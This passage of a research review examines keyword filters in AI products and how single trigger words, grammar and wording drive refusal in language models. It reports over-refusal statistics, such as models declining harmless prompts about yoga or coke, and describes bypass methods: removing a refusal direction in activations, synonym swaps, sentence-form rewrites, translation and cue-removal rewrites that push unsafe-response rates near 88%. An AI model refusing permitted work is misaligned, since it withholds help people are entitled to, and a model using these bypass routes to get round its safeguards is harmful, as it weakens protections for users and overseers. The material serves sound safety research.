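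These failures were similar to those Jones had complained about. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes his letter as saying that one of the most concerning risks is the generator adding harmful content to harmless requests. A list of forbidden prompts is badly suited to preventing this. Blocking the innocent phrase "car accident" would prevent people from making legitimate pictures, and the generator would be just as likely to add something unpleasant to the next request. Checking the finished image would address the problem more directly. Jones said that ChatGPT, which used the same underlying image model from OpenAI, already had safeguards that dealt with many of the problems.

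OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that Microsoft had already blocked certain terms in November 2023, when the tool was still called Bing Image Creator, after users made offensive pictures with Disney's intellectual property. Neowin's *Microsoft has blocked the use of more text prompts* reports that four months later CNBC could still make a picture of Elsa, from Disney's *Frozen*, in front of wrecked buildings.

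### Why companies use lists anyway

Speed is the most obvious reason to block specific names and phrases. Jones had been raising his concerns inside Microsoft for about three months, and the company added new blocks within two days of the concerns becoming public. Hood's lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days. Adding an entry to a list takes minutes and costs almost nothing, while retraining a model takes much longer and may not remove the false statement.

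Lists are also more predictable than models. Zittrain argues that small changes in a prompt can produce very different answers, so only a coarse filter can reliably remove a particular word. That is true of the exact word, and it may be enough for someone who wants a chatbot to stop writing his name. But the filter doesn't necessarily remove the information, as the middle initial showed.

A list of blocked names is also easy to explain to lawyers. The company can show a complainant that the name no longer appears, and the complainant can check. Techdirt concedes that blocking names may be the least costly answer to nuisance legal threats, but calls it neither sustainable nor scalable. A handful of names is manageable, but a filter with thousands, many of them common, would interrupt many ordinary conversations.

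Hood dropped his plan to sue, but the filter may have had little to do with it. Wilding writes in *Test case tanks* that he dropped it because it would be hard to fight an American company and to prove that enough people had seen the false claim. Wilding also says that a newer version of ChatGPT no longer repeated the claim. The name filter could explain that, since Ars Technica had seen ChatGPT break off at Hood's name in mid-2023.

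Blocking a person's name may not satisfy European data protection law. The privacy organisation noyb's 2024 complaint, *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it*, concerns a man whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts containing his name, but that would hide everything else about him too. noyb later complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a murderer. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* reports noyb's argument that blocking does not meet the law's accuracy requirement. ChatGPT has since stopped producing the false story about Holmen. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb credits ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. If noyb is right, better information fixed the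 error without blocking his name.

Word lists are still used beyond Amazon's and Microsoft's business tools and the Chinese services. Meta seems to have blocked the name of the conservative activist Robby Starbuck in its chatbot, Meta AI, after the chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. HotAir's *Robby Starbuck Sues Meta Over False Claims Its AI Made About Him* (2025) notes that by April 2025 the chatbot was answering direct questions about him with a stock apology. Outsiders can't tell whether an exact-match rule produced the apology.

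Meta's block on Robby Starbuck's name covered too little. In his lawsuit, which The Daily Signal summarises, Starbuck says that Meta removed his name from written replies while its voice feature kept making false claims about him. He also told reporters that his name still appeared in news stories within Meta AI, and that users could then ask for more about him. Fortune reported that Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised and admitted that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". The two sides later settled. Under the agreement, Starbuck will advise Meta on reducing political bias and invented information in its models, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

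## How much a single word changes whether a model refuses

Trained refusals can depend on particular words too. A trigger word only makes a refusal more likely, so researchers have to send the same request many times, with and without the word, and count the refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this with eight open-weight models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. Adding one irrelevant word with a harmful meaning raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing one word of a harmless request with a synonym lowered the rate by 3 to 28 points.

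### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Many of the study's prompts come from two collections that other researchers built to measure over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing as little as possible, so that killing a Python process (stopping a running program) became killing a person. A model that always refuses or never refuses will fail on one of the two sets.

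Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6% when run with the standing instructions Meta originally supplied. When asked the question about coke, it declined to help anyone obtain illegal drugs. Without Meta's instructions, it fully refused 14%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to certain words or phrases.

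Handwritten collections stay small, and newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest's safe prompts, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of prompts for *OR-Bench*. They had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts and then rewrite each as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, and about 80,000 passed. *OR-Bench* also includes a hard set of about 1,300 harmless prompts that several leading models had refused, and some 600 harmful prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean that both refusal rates put the models in the same order).

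Commercial models still refuse many of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent both collections to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models themselves refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts but 6% to 33% of OR-Bench's hard ones. Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the hard prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% before the model could finish an answer. Counting every failed request as a refusal by the model would have put its rate at 23.6%.

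These collections can't show how much any one word contributes to a refusal, because prompts on different subjects differ in far more than a word. Even XSTest's matched pairs change the meaning along with the wording.

### Refusal as a direction

To isolate the effect of a word, Zhang and colleagues examined the models' activations as well as their answers. Activations are the long list of numbers that each layer of a model produces for every token in a prompt. A list of 4,000 numbers is a point in 4,000-dimensional space, and any change in the numbers moves the point in some direction.

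Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in a model's activations has a large influence on refusal. They calculated it by subtracting the model's average activations for 128 harmless instructions from its average for 128 harmful ones, measured after the instruction ended and just before the model answered. In 13 open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding this difference to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing the part of the activations along this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Both changes require access to the model's internals, so nobody can make them through a chat window.

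Later work found more than one refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or saying that a question lacks necessary details. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, where identical directions would be at zero and unrelated ones at about 90. Adding any of the 11 made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mostly affected how they phrased the refusal. Joad and colleagues concluded that the kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features are specific to particular kinds. They tested only three models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

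Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be partly separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in one multilingual model, the direction for recognising harm is nearly at right angles to the one for writing a refusal, and the two are strongest in different layers. Such a model could recognise a harmful request and still answer it.

### Separating the word from the request

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by comparing whole harmful requests with whole harmless ones. These requests differ in both vocabulary and purpose, so the comparison can't show which difference the model reacts to. Zhang and colleagues changed one word in a request and kept the rest the same.

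The experiment used 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word, such as "bomb", and a neutral word matched for length, such as "garden". Adding each word to the end of each prompt gave 2,304 combinations of prompt and pair, each with a harmful and a neutral version. For each combination, *D* is the harmful version's activations minus the neutral version's, read at a late layer at the last two tokens before the answer. *D* leaves out whatever the two versions have in common, including the request itself and the oddity of a stray word at the end.

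The size and direction of *D* still vary from one combination to the next, so the researchers split it into four parts:

*D* = μ + *A* + *B* + *I*

The first part, μ, is the average of *D* over all combinations, which is the shift that harm words cause in general. *A* is the difference between one prompt's average and μ, and *B* is the same difference for one pair of words. *I* is the remainder, the effect specific to that word in that prompt.

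As a small example of the arithmetic, suppose the pizzeria's model has learned to refuse recipes with pineapple or durian, and that each shift is a single number instead of thousands.

| Prompt | Shift from "pineapple" | Shift from "durian" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a pizza recipe | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Asks for the opening hours | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Here μ is 3. The recipe request averages 4, so its *A* is 1, and "pineapple" averages 4.5, so its *B* is 1.5. μ, *A* and *B* add up to 5.5, but the shift for "pineapple" in the recipe request is 6, so *I* is 0.5. With real activations, the same calculation applies to each number in the list.

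The researchers developed the method on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. At one of the two tokens, μ made up 30% of the total squared size of the shifts, *A* 32%, *B* 15% and *I* 23%, so most of the reaction depended on the particular prompt or word. But different harm words pushed the activations in similar directions. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity with μ of at least 0.82. The three exceptions, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also had the weakest effects on refusal, although anyone writing a word list by hand would probably start with words like these.

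To check whether the average μ also held for new examples, Zhang and colleagues divided the prompts and the words into four groups each. They tested each combination of prompt and word against a version of μ computed without that prompt's group or that word's group. The shift still pointed the same way as μ in 95% of cases. Combinations with a larger shift along μ also tended to have a larger rise in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after the researchers adjusted for differences between prompts and between words.

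### Adding and subtracting the shift

That correlation doesn't prove that the shift causes refusals, because a harm word might move the activations along μ but raise refusal through a different mechanism. Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping the text the same and changing the activations directly.

Subtracting a fraction *a* of the shared shift μ from the harmful version and adding the same amount to the neutral version changes the gap between them from *D* to *D* − 2*a*μ. Setting *a* = ½ removes the shared shift from the gap and leaves *A*, *B* and *I* unchanged. In 288 combinations on Qwen3.5-4B, subtracting half of μ lowered refusal of the harmful version by 8.0 points, and adding half of μ raised refusal of the neutral version by 8.6 points.

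A larger change had a larger effect. The researchers computed μ separately for each of the eight models, then subtracted 1.5 times μ after adding a harm word to a prompt. This lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, undoing 41% to 92% of the increase the word had caused. Adding 1.5 times μ to prompts without an extra word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points.

Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. Because these might have disturbed the models less than μ did, the researchers also enlarged a random direction until it altered the models' predictions on harmless prompts as much as μ did. It still had less effect than μ in every model. This is good evidence that the shared shift is a cause of refusal, though other causes probably matter as much in Llama-3.2-3B, where subtracting the shift undid only 41% of the rise.

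The shift affects over-refusal more than justified refusal, at least in Qwen3.5-4B. Subtracting three times μ lowered refusal of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts by 21.5 points, from 88.6%, and refusal of its harmful prompts by only 4.1 points, from 98.6%. The model still refused about two thirds of the harmless prompts, so removing its general reaction to harm words left most of its over-refusal in place.

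Zhang and colleagues also found that nearly all of the shift in Qwen3.5-4B came from the later layers of the network, after the model had read the word in question. When it was about to answer, the model gave a harm word no more attention than its neutral partner, although earlier work by Chenyu Shi and others had traced over-refusal to extra attention to harmful words.

### Adding one word

To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers took 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered at least some of the time. They added one of 99 harm words unrelated to the request. Each model answered every version ten times, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked whether each answer contained a sentence declining the request.

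Putting the word at the end of the prompt raised refusal by 10 points in the smallest of the five Qwen3.5 models (0.8 billion parameters) and by 49 points in the largest (27 billion). These were the least and most sensitive models, respectively, so greater size didn't make the models less sensitive. Putting the same word in the middle of the prompt had a smaller effect, from 0 to 21 points.

Refusal of harmless requests can be just as sensitive to individual words. The researchers took 20 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and added words with especially large shifts. These words raised the refusal rate by an average of 37 percentage points compared with neutral words. A keyword rule listing these words would have blocked all of the messages, but the model still answered more than half.

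In a separate chat, Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the added word as the one that didn't belong. Refusal rose by 19 to 33 points even on prompts where the model identified the word more than 90% of the time, so recognising the mistake there evidently didn't help it ignore the word when responding to the prompt itself.

In 98.6% of its refusals of the ordinary prompts, Qwen3.5-4B treated the added word as part of the request. A person might also hesitate over a message about cooking that ended with the name of a violent crime. Some of the rise in refusals may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about a strange message, which makes the experiment weaker evidence that the model reacts mechanically to words.

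### Ranking 71,583 words

The researchers measured how far individual words moved a model along μ. They took 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, added each of 71,583 words to the end of each prompt, and averaged each word's shifts across the prompts. Ranking the words by average shift gave almost the same order in two halves of the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes raised refusal the most. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile, with roughly 2,000 words above it. The words at the bottom of the ranking lowered refusal, and people are apparently bad at guessing which words will do so. Zhang and colleagues had chosen 24 candidates by hand, in six groups, and none of the groups reliably lowered refusal.

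The order of the words depends a good deal on the kind of prompt they appear in. When the researchers repeated the scan with 40 plainly harmless prompts that the model almost never refused, "bomb" dropped to the 70th percentile, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.32.

The rankings also differ between models. The other seven models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with Qwen3.5-4B's. Still, 60 words were in the top 1% (about 716 words) of all eight rankings. Unrelated rankings would almost certainly have had no such words in common.

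To test whether the rankings predicted actual refusals, the researchers picked 40 words from across the range that they had not used to compute μ and added them to new prompts that each model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by 16.5 points and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. In the other seven models, the gap between top and bottom was 32 to 71 points. The rank correlation between a word's position in a model's own ranking and its effect on refusal ranged from 0.54 in Llama to 0.96 in the smallest Qwen model, so the rankings predict refusal much less precisely in some models than in others.

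### Replacing one word

Replacing a word already in the request avoids adding one that looks out of place. For harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard set that the models refused, the researchers used μ to find a word that contributed to the refusal and replaced it with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that had little influence on μ changed them by at most 2 points, so rewording alone didn't explain the drop.

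In a later run, the researchers used each model's own ranking to choose the word and the synonym, and refusal fell by 5 to 29 points. They also replaced a word in harmful prompts from OR-Bench, where refusal fell by 8 to 23 points. The table shows these results beside the effect of adding a harm word. All figures are changes in percentage points. The last column gives the change in the share of answers to harmful prompts that a guard model, GuardReasoner-8B, classified as harmful.

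| Model | Refusal after adding a harm word | Refusal after one synonym, harmless prompts | Refusal after one synonym, harmful prompts | Harmful answers after the synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | +10 | −14.5 | −15.7 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +38 | −24.6 | −19.5 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +37 | −27.8 | −11.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +46 | −23.2 | −9.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +49 | −28.7 | −7.6 | +0.4 |
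| Llama-3.2-3B | +29 | −5.2 | −22.6 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | +18 | −26.1 | −12.4 | +2.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | +11 | −20.4 | −17.4 | +1.2 |

From the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model upward, the effect on harmful prompts shrank as the models grew, while the effect on harmless prompts did not. The larger models were better at refusing harmful requests in unfamiliar words, but still relied on vocabulary when they refused harmless ones. Llama's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell only slightly because it refused just 12.7% of them to begin with.

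The share of answers that were harmful rose by at most 0.04, much less than the share of refusals fell. Answers that changed the subject without saying so counted as neither refusals nor harmful answers, which probably explains part of the difference. The fall in refusals so greatly overstates how much dangerous help the rewording produced.

### Does the model react to the word or the request?

The models reacted to how a word was used in the sentence and didn't apply anything like a keyword rule. In XSTest, safe and unsafe prompts often share the trigger word "kill". The activations for a randomly chosen unsafe prompt still scored higher along the direction μ than those for a randomly chosen safe one at least 94% of the time.

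Sometimes a request can't be expressed without a word that names the harm, and reacting to that word is then hardly a defect. The researchers could replace a word in only 64% of the harmful prompts. For about a quarter, no harmless word had the same meaning, and the remaining 11% failed technical checks.

Most of the effect came from removing the trigger word rather than from the choice of synonym. In the harmless prompts, replacing the trigger word with a random harmless synonym lowered refusal by 4 to 24 points. Using the lowest-ranked synonym instead lowered it by only another 2 to 8 points, and this difference was statistically significant in just three of the seven models used to confirm the results. The ranking is therefore more useful for finding words that cause over-refusal than for choosing their replacements.

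A more serious doubt is whether the synonyms preserved the meaning. Zhang and colleagues used two other models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, to check whether the original and edited prompts made the same request. In the first run on harmless prompts, Luna classified only 61% of the replacements as the same request and Haiku 79%. For the harmful prompts, the figures were 58% and 71%. Among replacements that both models classified as the same request, refusal fell by 2–16 points rather than 3–28 for the harmless prompts, and by 1–10 rather than 8–23 for the harmful ones. No human annotators checked the meaning. The smaller ranges are probably closer to the effect of wording alone, and for harmful requests the lower end is close to zero.

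The results may not carry over to the leading commercial models, because Zhang and colleagues tested no closed model. They also used only English prompts. Anyone with access to a closed model could repeat the experiments that add or replace words, since these need only the model's answers, but computing μ or the ranking requires its activations. The tester would also have to separate the model's own refusals from blocks by outside software. Such blocks accounted for most of Opus 5's failures in Jordan's tests.

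Large commercial systems can be sensitive to how a request is presented. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. In one task, 89% of requests were refused when the gamble came first, compared with 1% when the sure outcome came first. The test changed the order of the options but not the vocabulary, and the refusals apparently came from a safety filter, so the results are weak evidence of how much word choice affects the model itself.

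The experiments also don't show that safety training created the sensitivity. Joad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Connor Kissane and others, who found that models already refuse some requests before they receive any training as chat assistants. Safety training may strengthen this existing tendency. It can also tie refusals to particular words, an effect Kim and Kim (2026) produced on purpose in *Refuse without Refusal*. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) links over-refusal to harmless phrases in the harmful training examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the word effects at several stages of safety training, which would show when they appear.

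## How safety training and safety tests come to depend on trigger words

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. If the harmful requests share a vocabulary that the ordinary ones lack, a model can get nearly every training example right by refusing whenever those words appear. Standard safety tests may not reveal this, because their harmful requests often use the same vocabulary.

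### Learning the word instead of the request

Suppose the pizzeria trains its assistant on 100 requests for pineapple recipes, which it should refuse, and 100 requests for other recipes, which it should answer. The assistant could get all 200 right either by refusing every request that contains "pineapple" or by understanding what the owner wants to prevent. The examples can't distinguish between these approaches because none resembles the request from the customer with the allergy. A model that relies on an easy cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but doesn't determine it is doing what researchers call shortcut learning.

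Once a model has found such a cue, training does little to replace it. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that when the cue already fits most examples, little learning signal remains to teach the feature that matters. In a simple yes-or-no classifier with the usual loss function, each example's signal is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. If the model gives refusal a 50% chance on a request it should refuse, the gap is 0.5. Once the word "pineapple" has raised that chance to 99%, the gap is 0.01, and the example has a fiftieth of its former influence. The allergy question would still produce a large gap if it were in the training data.

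Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *DeShortcut-Align* when they trained a reasoning model with rewards for safe answers. In the first 40 steps, the model came to depend on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Between steps 40 and 100, it depended less on the template but refused more and more harmless requests, which the researchers attribute to sensitive words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the learning signal weakened. The study comes close to the stage-by-stage measurement that Zhang and colleagues had suggested, but it measured over-refusal as a whole, so the role of individual words is an inference.

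A model can also learn to refuse because of harmless wording in harmful training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this with harmful training requests from which GPT-4o had removed only the harmful content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests at first and all of them after training on refusals alone. When ordinary requests with helpful answers had 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. It also refused 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details, so it was responding to something broader than exact phrases.

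The researchers then trained the model on harmless requests of this kind, paired with helpful answers. Training on just 248 of them reduced refusals of harmless requests much more than training on about 22,000 general instructions. With the general instructions, the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems and nearly all of OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts. With the 248 requests, it refused 1% and 59%. The share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%, depending on the test. The researchers measured refusals with a keyword rule from earlier work, which counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

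Liu, Sun and colleagues used a similar remedy. They masked each word of a harmful request in turn to find the ones that most affected the refusal, then had GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words. Combined with a measure to reduce dependence on the template, this cut over-refusal by more than 58%. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports the same effect for task format. A model trained to refuse harmful multiple-choice questions began to refuse harmless ones too, until the researchers added harmless questions in the same format.

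### Text that safety training doesn't cover

A model that relies on a trigger word refuses harmless requests that contain it and may answer harmful requests that don't. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered an explanation for the second error that applies well beyond vocabulary. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses a far larger and more varied collection of text than safety training. The model therefore learns to follow requests in many forms that it has never seen refused. They called this mismatched generalisation, because the model's ability to follow requests extends to unusual forms that its tendency to refuse doesn't cover.

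Wei and colleagues combined this idea with a second one, that being helpful can conflict with being safe, to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 that succeeded on more than 96% of the test prompts. They argued that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since a larger model learns more from pretraining while its safety data may stay as narrow as before. They concluded that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, so that a filter would recognize whatever the model can understand.

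The mismatch described in 2023 persists, according to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), and researchers now know more about where it arises, including in languages other than English. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that attacks that failed in English succeeded against several models after translation, and that requests adapted to local culture exposed further failures. They turned harmful prompts into templates, translated them into 60 languages and filled them with harmful or harmless local details. Training on this material improved safety beyond English, as the 2023 account would predict.

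Later training can also reopen the gap. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes three models trained on mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. Their improved reasoning carried over to other subjects, but they also answered substantially more harmful requests. Training on the same problems and solutions without the reasoning caused a much smaller increase. The mathematics was harmless in both cases, so a developer who checks only the content of new training data could miss the effect.

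### Tying refusal to one keyword

These studies leave open whether a model can learn from refusals in its training data to associate refusing with one particular word. Kim and Kim tested this directly in *Refuse without Refusal*. They split the model answers in a safety dataset into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They then trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier instruction training, on 256 harmful queries and 1,024 ordinary instructions.

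Each query contained one of five keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". The training data had five variants. In each, only the answers to queries with one chosen keyword, roughly 51 answers, began with a refusal statement. The other answers to harmful queries gave only the rationale. The researchers tested each resulting model on harmless queries that resembled harmful ones, 50 per keyword. The table shows the share of these queries that the models answered.

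| Keyword in the harmless query | No refusal statements in training | Statements tied to this keyword | Statements tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For each of the five keywords, the model trained to refuse on that word answered the fewest queries containing it. If the choice of keyword made no difference, each model would have a one-in-five chance of answering the fewest queries with its own word, and all five would do so about once in 3,125 times.

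The sizes of the effects are less certain, because a single query accounts for 2 percentage points. The models answered only three fewer of the 50 "kill" queries. The share of "money" queries they answered fell by 24 points when the refusals were tied to "money", but it also fell by 18 points when they were tied to any other keyword, so only 6 points are specific to the word. The models answered "money" queries least often to begin with, and perhaps any refusal statement in training was enough to make them refuse the borderline ones.

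Kim and Kim propose dropping the refusal statement and training on rationales alone, preferably ones that name the requested act. Llama answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts after training on both the refusal statement and rationales, 71% after training on rationales alone, and 80% when those rationales were specific to the request. The corresponding figures for a version of Mistral 7B were 49%, 75% and 83%.

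The change made the models slightly less safe. With specific rationales, the share of requests Llama answered in two sets of harmful requests rose from 2% in each to 4% and 5%. Mistral's rates rose from 1% and 0% to 6% and 8%, although the new rates were only 5% and 1% according to a second judge, GPT-5.1. On four collections of requests designed to evade refusals, models trained on rationales alone did about as well as those trained on both parts.

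The refusal wording was only part of the problem. When the researchers put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, nearly as few as with an apology. Replacing the original refusal wording with 15 different statements raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. A model may easily learn to link a fixed opening to a risky word, and once it has written that opening, it is likely to continue with the warning that always followed in training.

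The researchers also removed words from the prompts one at a time to see which most influenced the first word of the answer. For 78 of 79 safe prompts, the model trained on rationales depended mainly on words that carried the meaning of the request. The model trained on both parts did so for only seven, and for 48 it depended on the risky word. The advantage of rationales held in models of up to 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 safety examples, far less data than commercial developers probably use.

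### Commands and other sentence forms

Safety training can tie refusal to grammar as well as vocabulary. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) took 100 harmful requests written as commands and had a language model rewrite each in seven other sentence forms. They tried every version ten times on each of 16 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, and counted a failure if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. Each model's failure rate was higher for the sentence form it handled worst than for commands, by 15 to 71 percentage points depending on the model.

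Counting the worst of ten tries makes models look less safe than they would in a single exchange. A request with a 5% chance of a harmful answer on each try would count as a failure about 40% of the time. But every form was scored this way, so the scoring doesn't explain why the forms differ. Larger models were not consistently safer. In three of the eight model families, the gap between commands and the weakest form was wider in the larger version.

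Klerings and colleagues found a likely cause in three public post-training datasets. Depending on the dataset and stage, 59% to 87% of the English prompts ended with a command. To see whether the models failed to recognise harm in other grammatical forms, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations for commands and tested them on the other forms. In the three models they show in detail, accuracy was around 70% for every form, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal signal of harm was modest, but it carried over to the other forms even though refusal did not. This refines the account by Wei and colleagues.

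In the small model Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also found an internal feature associated with commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request that it had previously answered in another form. Strengthening random features did this only 18% of the time. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse about half to two thirds of the harmless lookalikes it had answered, so the effect wasn't simply better detection of harm.

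Klerings and colleagues trained a Llama base model once with safety examples written only as commands and once with the same requests in many forms. With the varied examples, failures fell from 85% to 8% on the form that had been weakest, but rose from 0% to 23% on ordinary commands, which became the new weakest form. The second model had seen fewer refusals of commands, while its ordinary training data still consisted mostly of commands to follow. A developer would therefore probably need to add examples in new forms without removing any written as commands. The researchers present the experiment as a test of what causes the failures, and doubt that anyone could balance a dataset against every possible cue.

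### What the standard tests contain

A model that has learned to refuse trigger words will do well on a test full of them. Three collections of harmful requests have strongly influenced safety testing. The oldest, AdvBench, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) and lists about 500 harmful behaviours as instructions. *HarmBench* (2024) was meant to make tests of attacks and defences comparable, and its first release covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. It contains 510 behaviours, according to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026).

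Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced the third, StrongREJECT, partly because they found the older prompts repetitive or vague. In AdvBench, 24 of the 520 prompts asked for bomb-making instructions. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories and a scoring rule that gives no credit for an answer merely because it isn't a refusal:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

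Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. An answer that rates 0.5 for being specific and 0.7 for being convincing scores 0.6, while a rambling answer with no useful content scores 0. When Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with human ratings of 1,361 answers, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48, while their own rule was off by 0.01. *REACT* (2026) uses 273 StrongREJECT prompts as its main test of whether a safety method works on new harmful requests.

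Repetition in AdvBench goes well beyond the bomb prompts. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) turned each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, where 1 is the maximum, over 45% of AdvBench's items were near-identical to another item. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, but its comparison sample of mathematics problems had only 3.5%. Such a measure may overstate the similarity of short instructions that begin with the same words, although Golchin and Wetter chose one meant to limit this.

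Duplicates make a test less precise than its size suggests. After merging items above a similarity threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter had 207 AdvBench requests left. If a model answers 2% of the full set, that is about ten items, which might all be versions of the same request. AdvBench was also one of the two harmful test sets in Kim and Kim's study, so the low rates there are weak evidence of how models handle requests worded differently, and the study's four additional collections are better evidence.

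### What happens when the overt cues are gone

Golchin and Wetter also found that the datasets overuse "triggering cues", words and phrases with obviously negative or sensitive associations. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without these cues while trying to keep the harmful intent. They then compared ten models' unsafe-response rates, the share of requests that received a harmful answer, on the two versions.

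| Dataset | Requests tested | Mean unsafe-response rate, original | Mean unsafe-response rate, cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues largely drive the models' refusals and that the datasets therefore overstate safety. The second conclusion is better supported than the first, because the rewriting changed the settings of requests as well as their words, and the main comparison doesn't separate these changes. Changing a single word had far smaller effects in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and Klerings and colleagues showed that grammar alone can matter a great deal. Testing the old words in a new setting, and new words in the old setting, would show how much the words and the setting each contribute.

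Removing the cues can also remove legitimate evidence of what a user wants. If a customer asks the pizzeria's assistant for a pizza with a sweet yellow fruit, the assistant might suggest pineapple without ignoring any sign that it should refuse. A judge who knows that the customer wanted pineapple would count this as a failure. Golchin and Wetter's judge similarly received a description of the original harmful intent, while the tested models saw only the rewritten request. Even a model that judged intent perfectly would presumably refuse less often when the intent was harder to see.

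The starting rates are low partly because of how the datasets were made. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the leading models of the time refused. Nobody had screened the rewritten prompts this way, so some rise was likely even if the new wording was no better at avoiding refusals.

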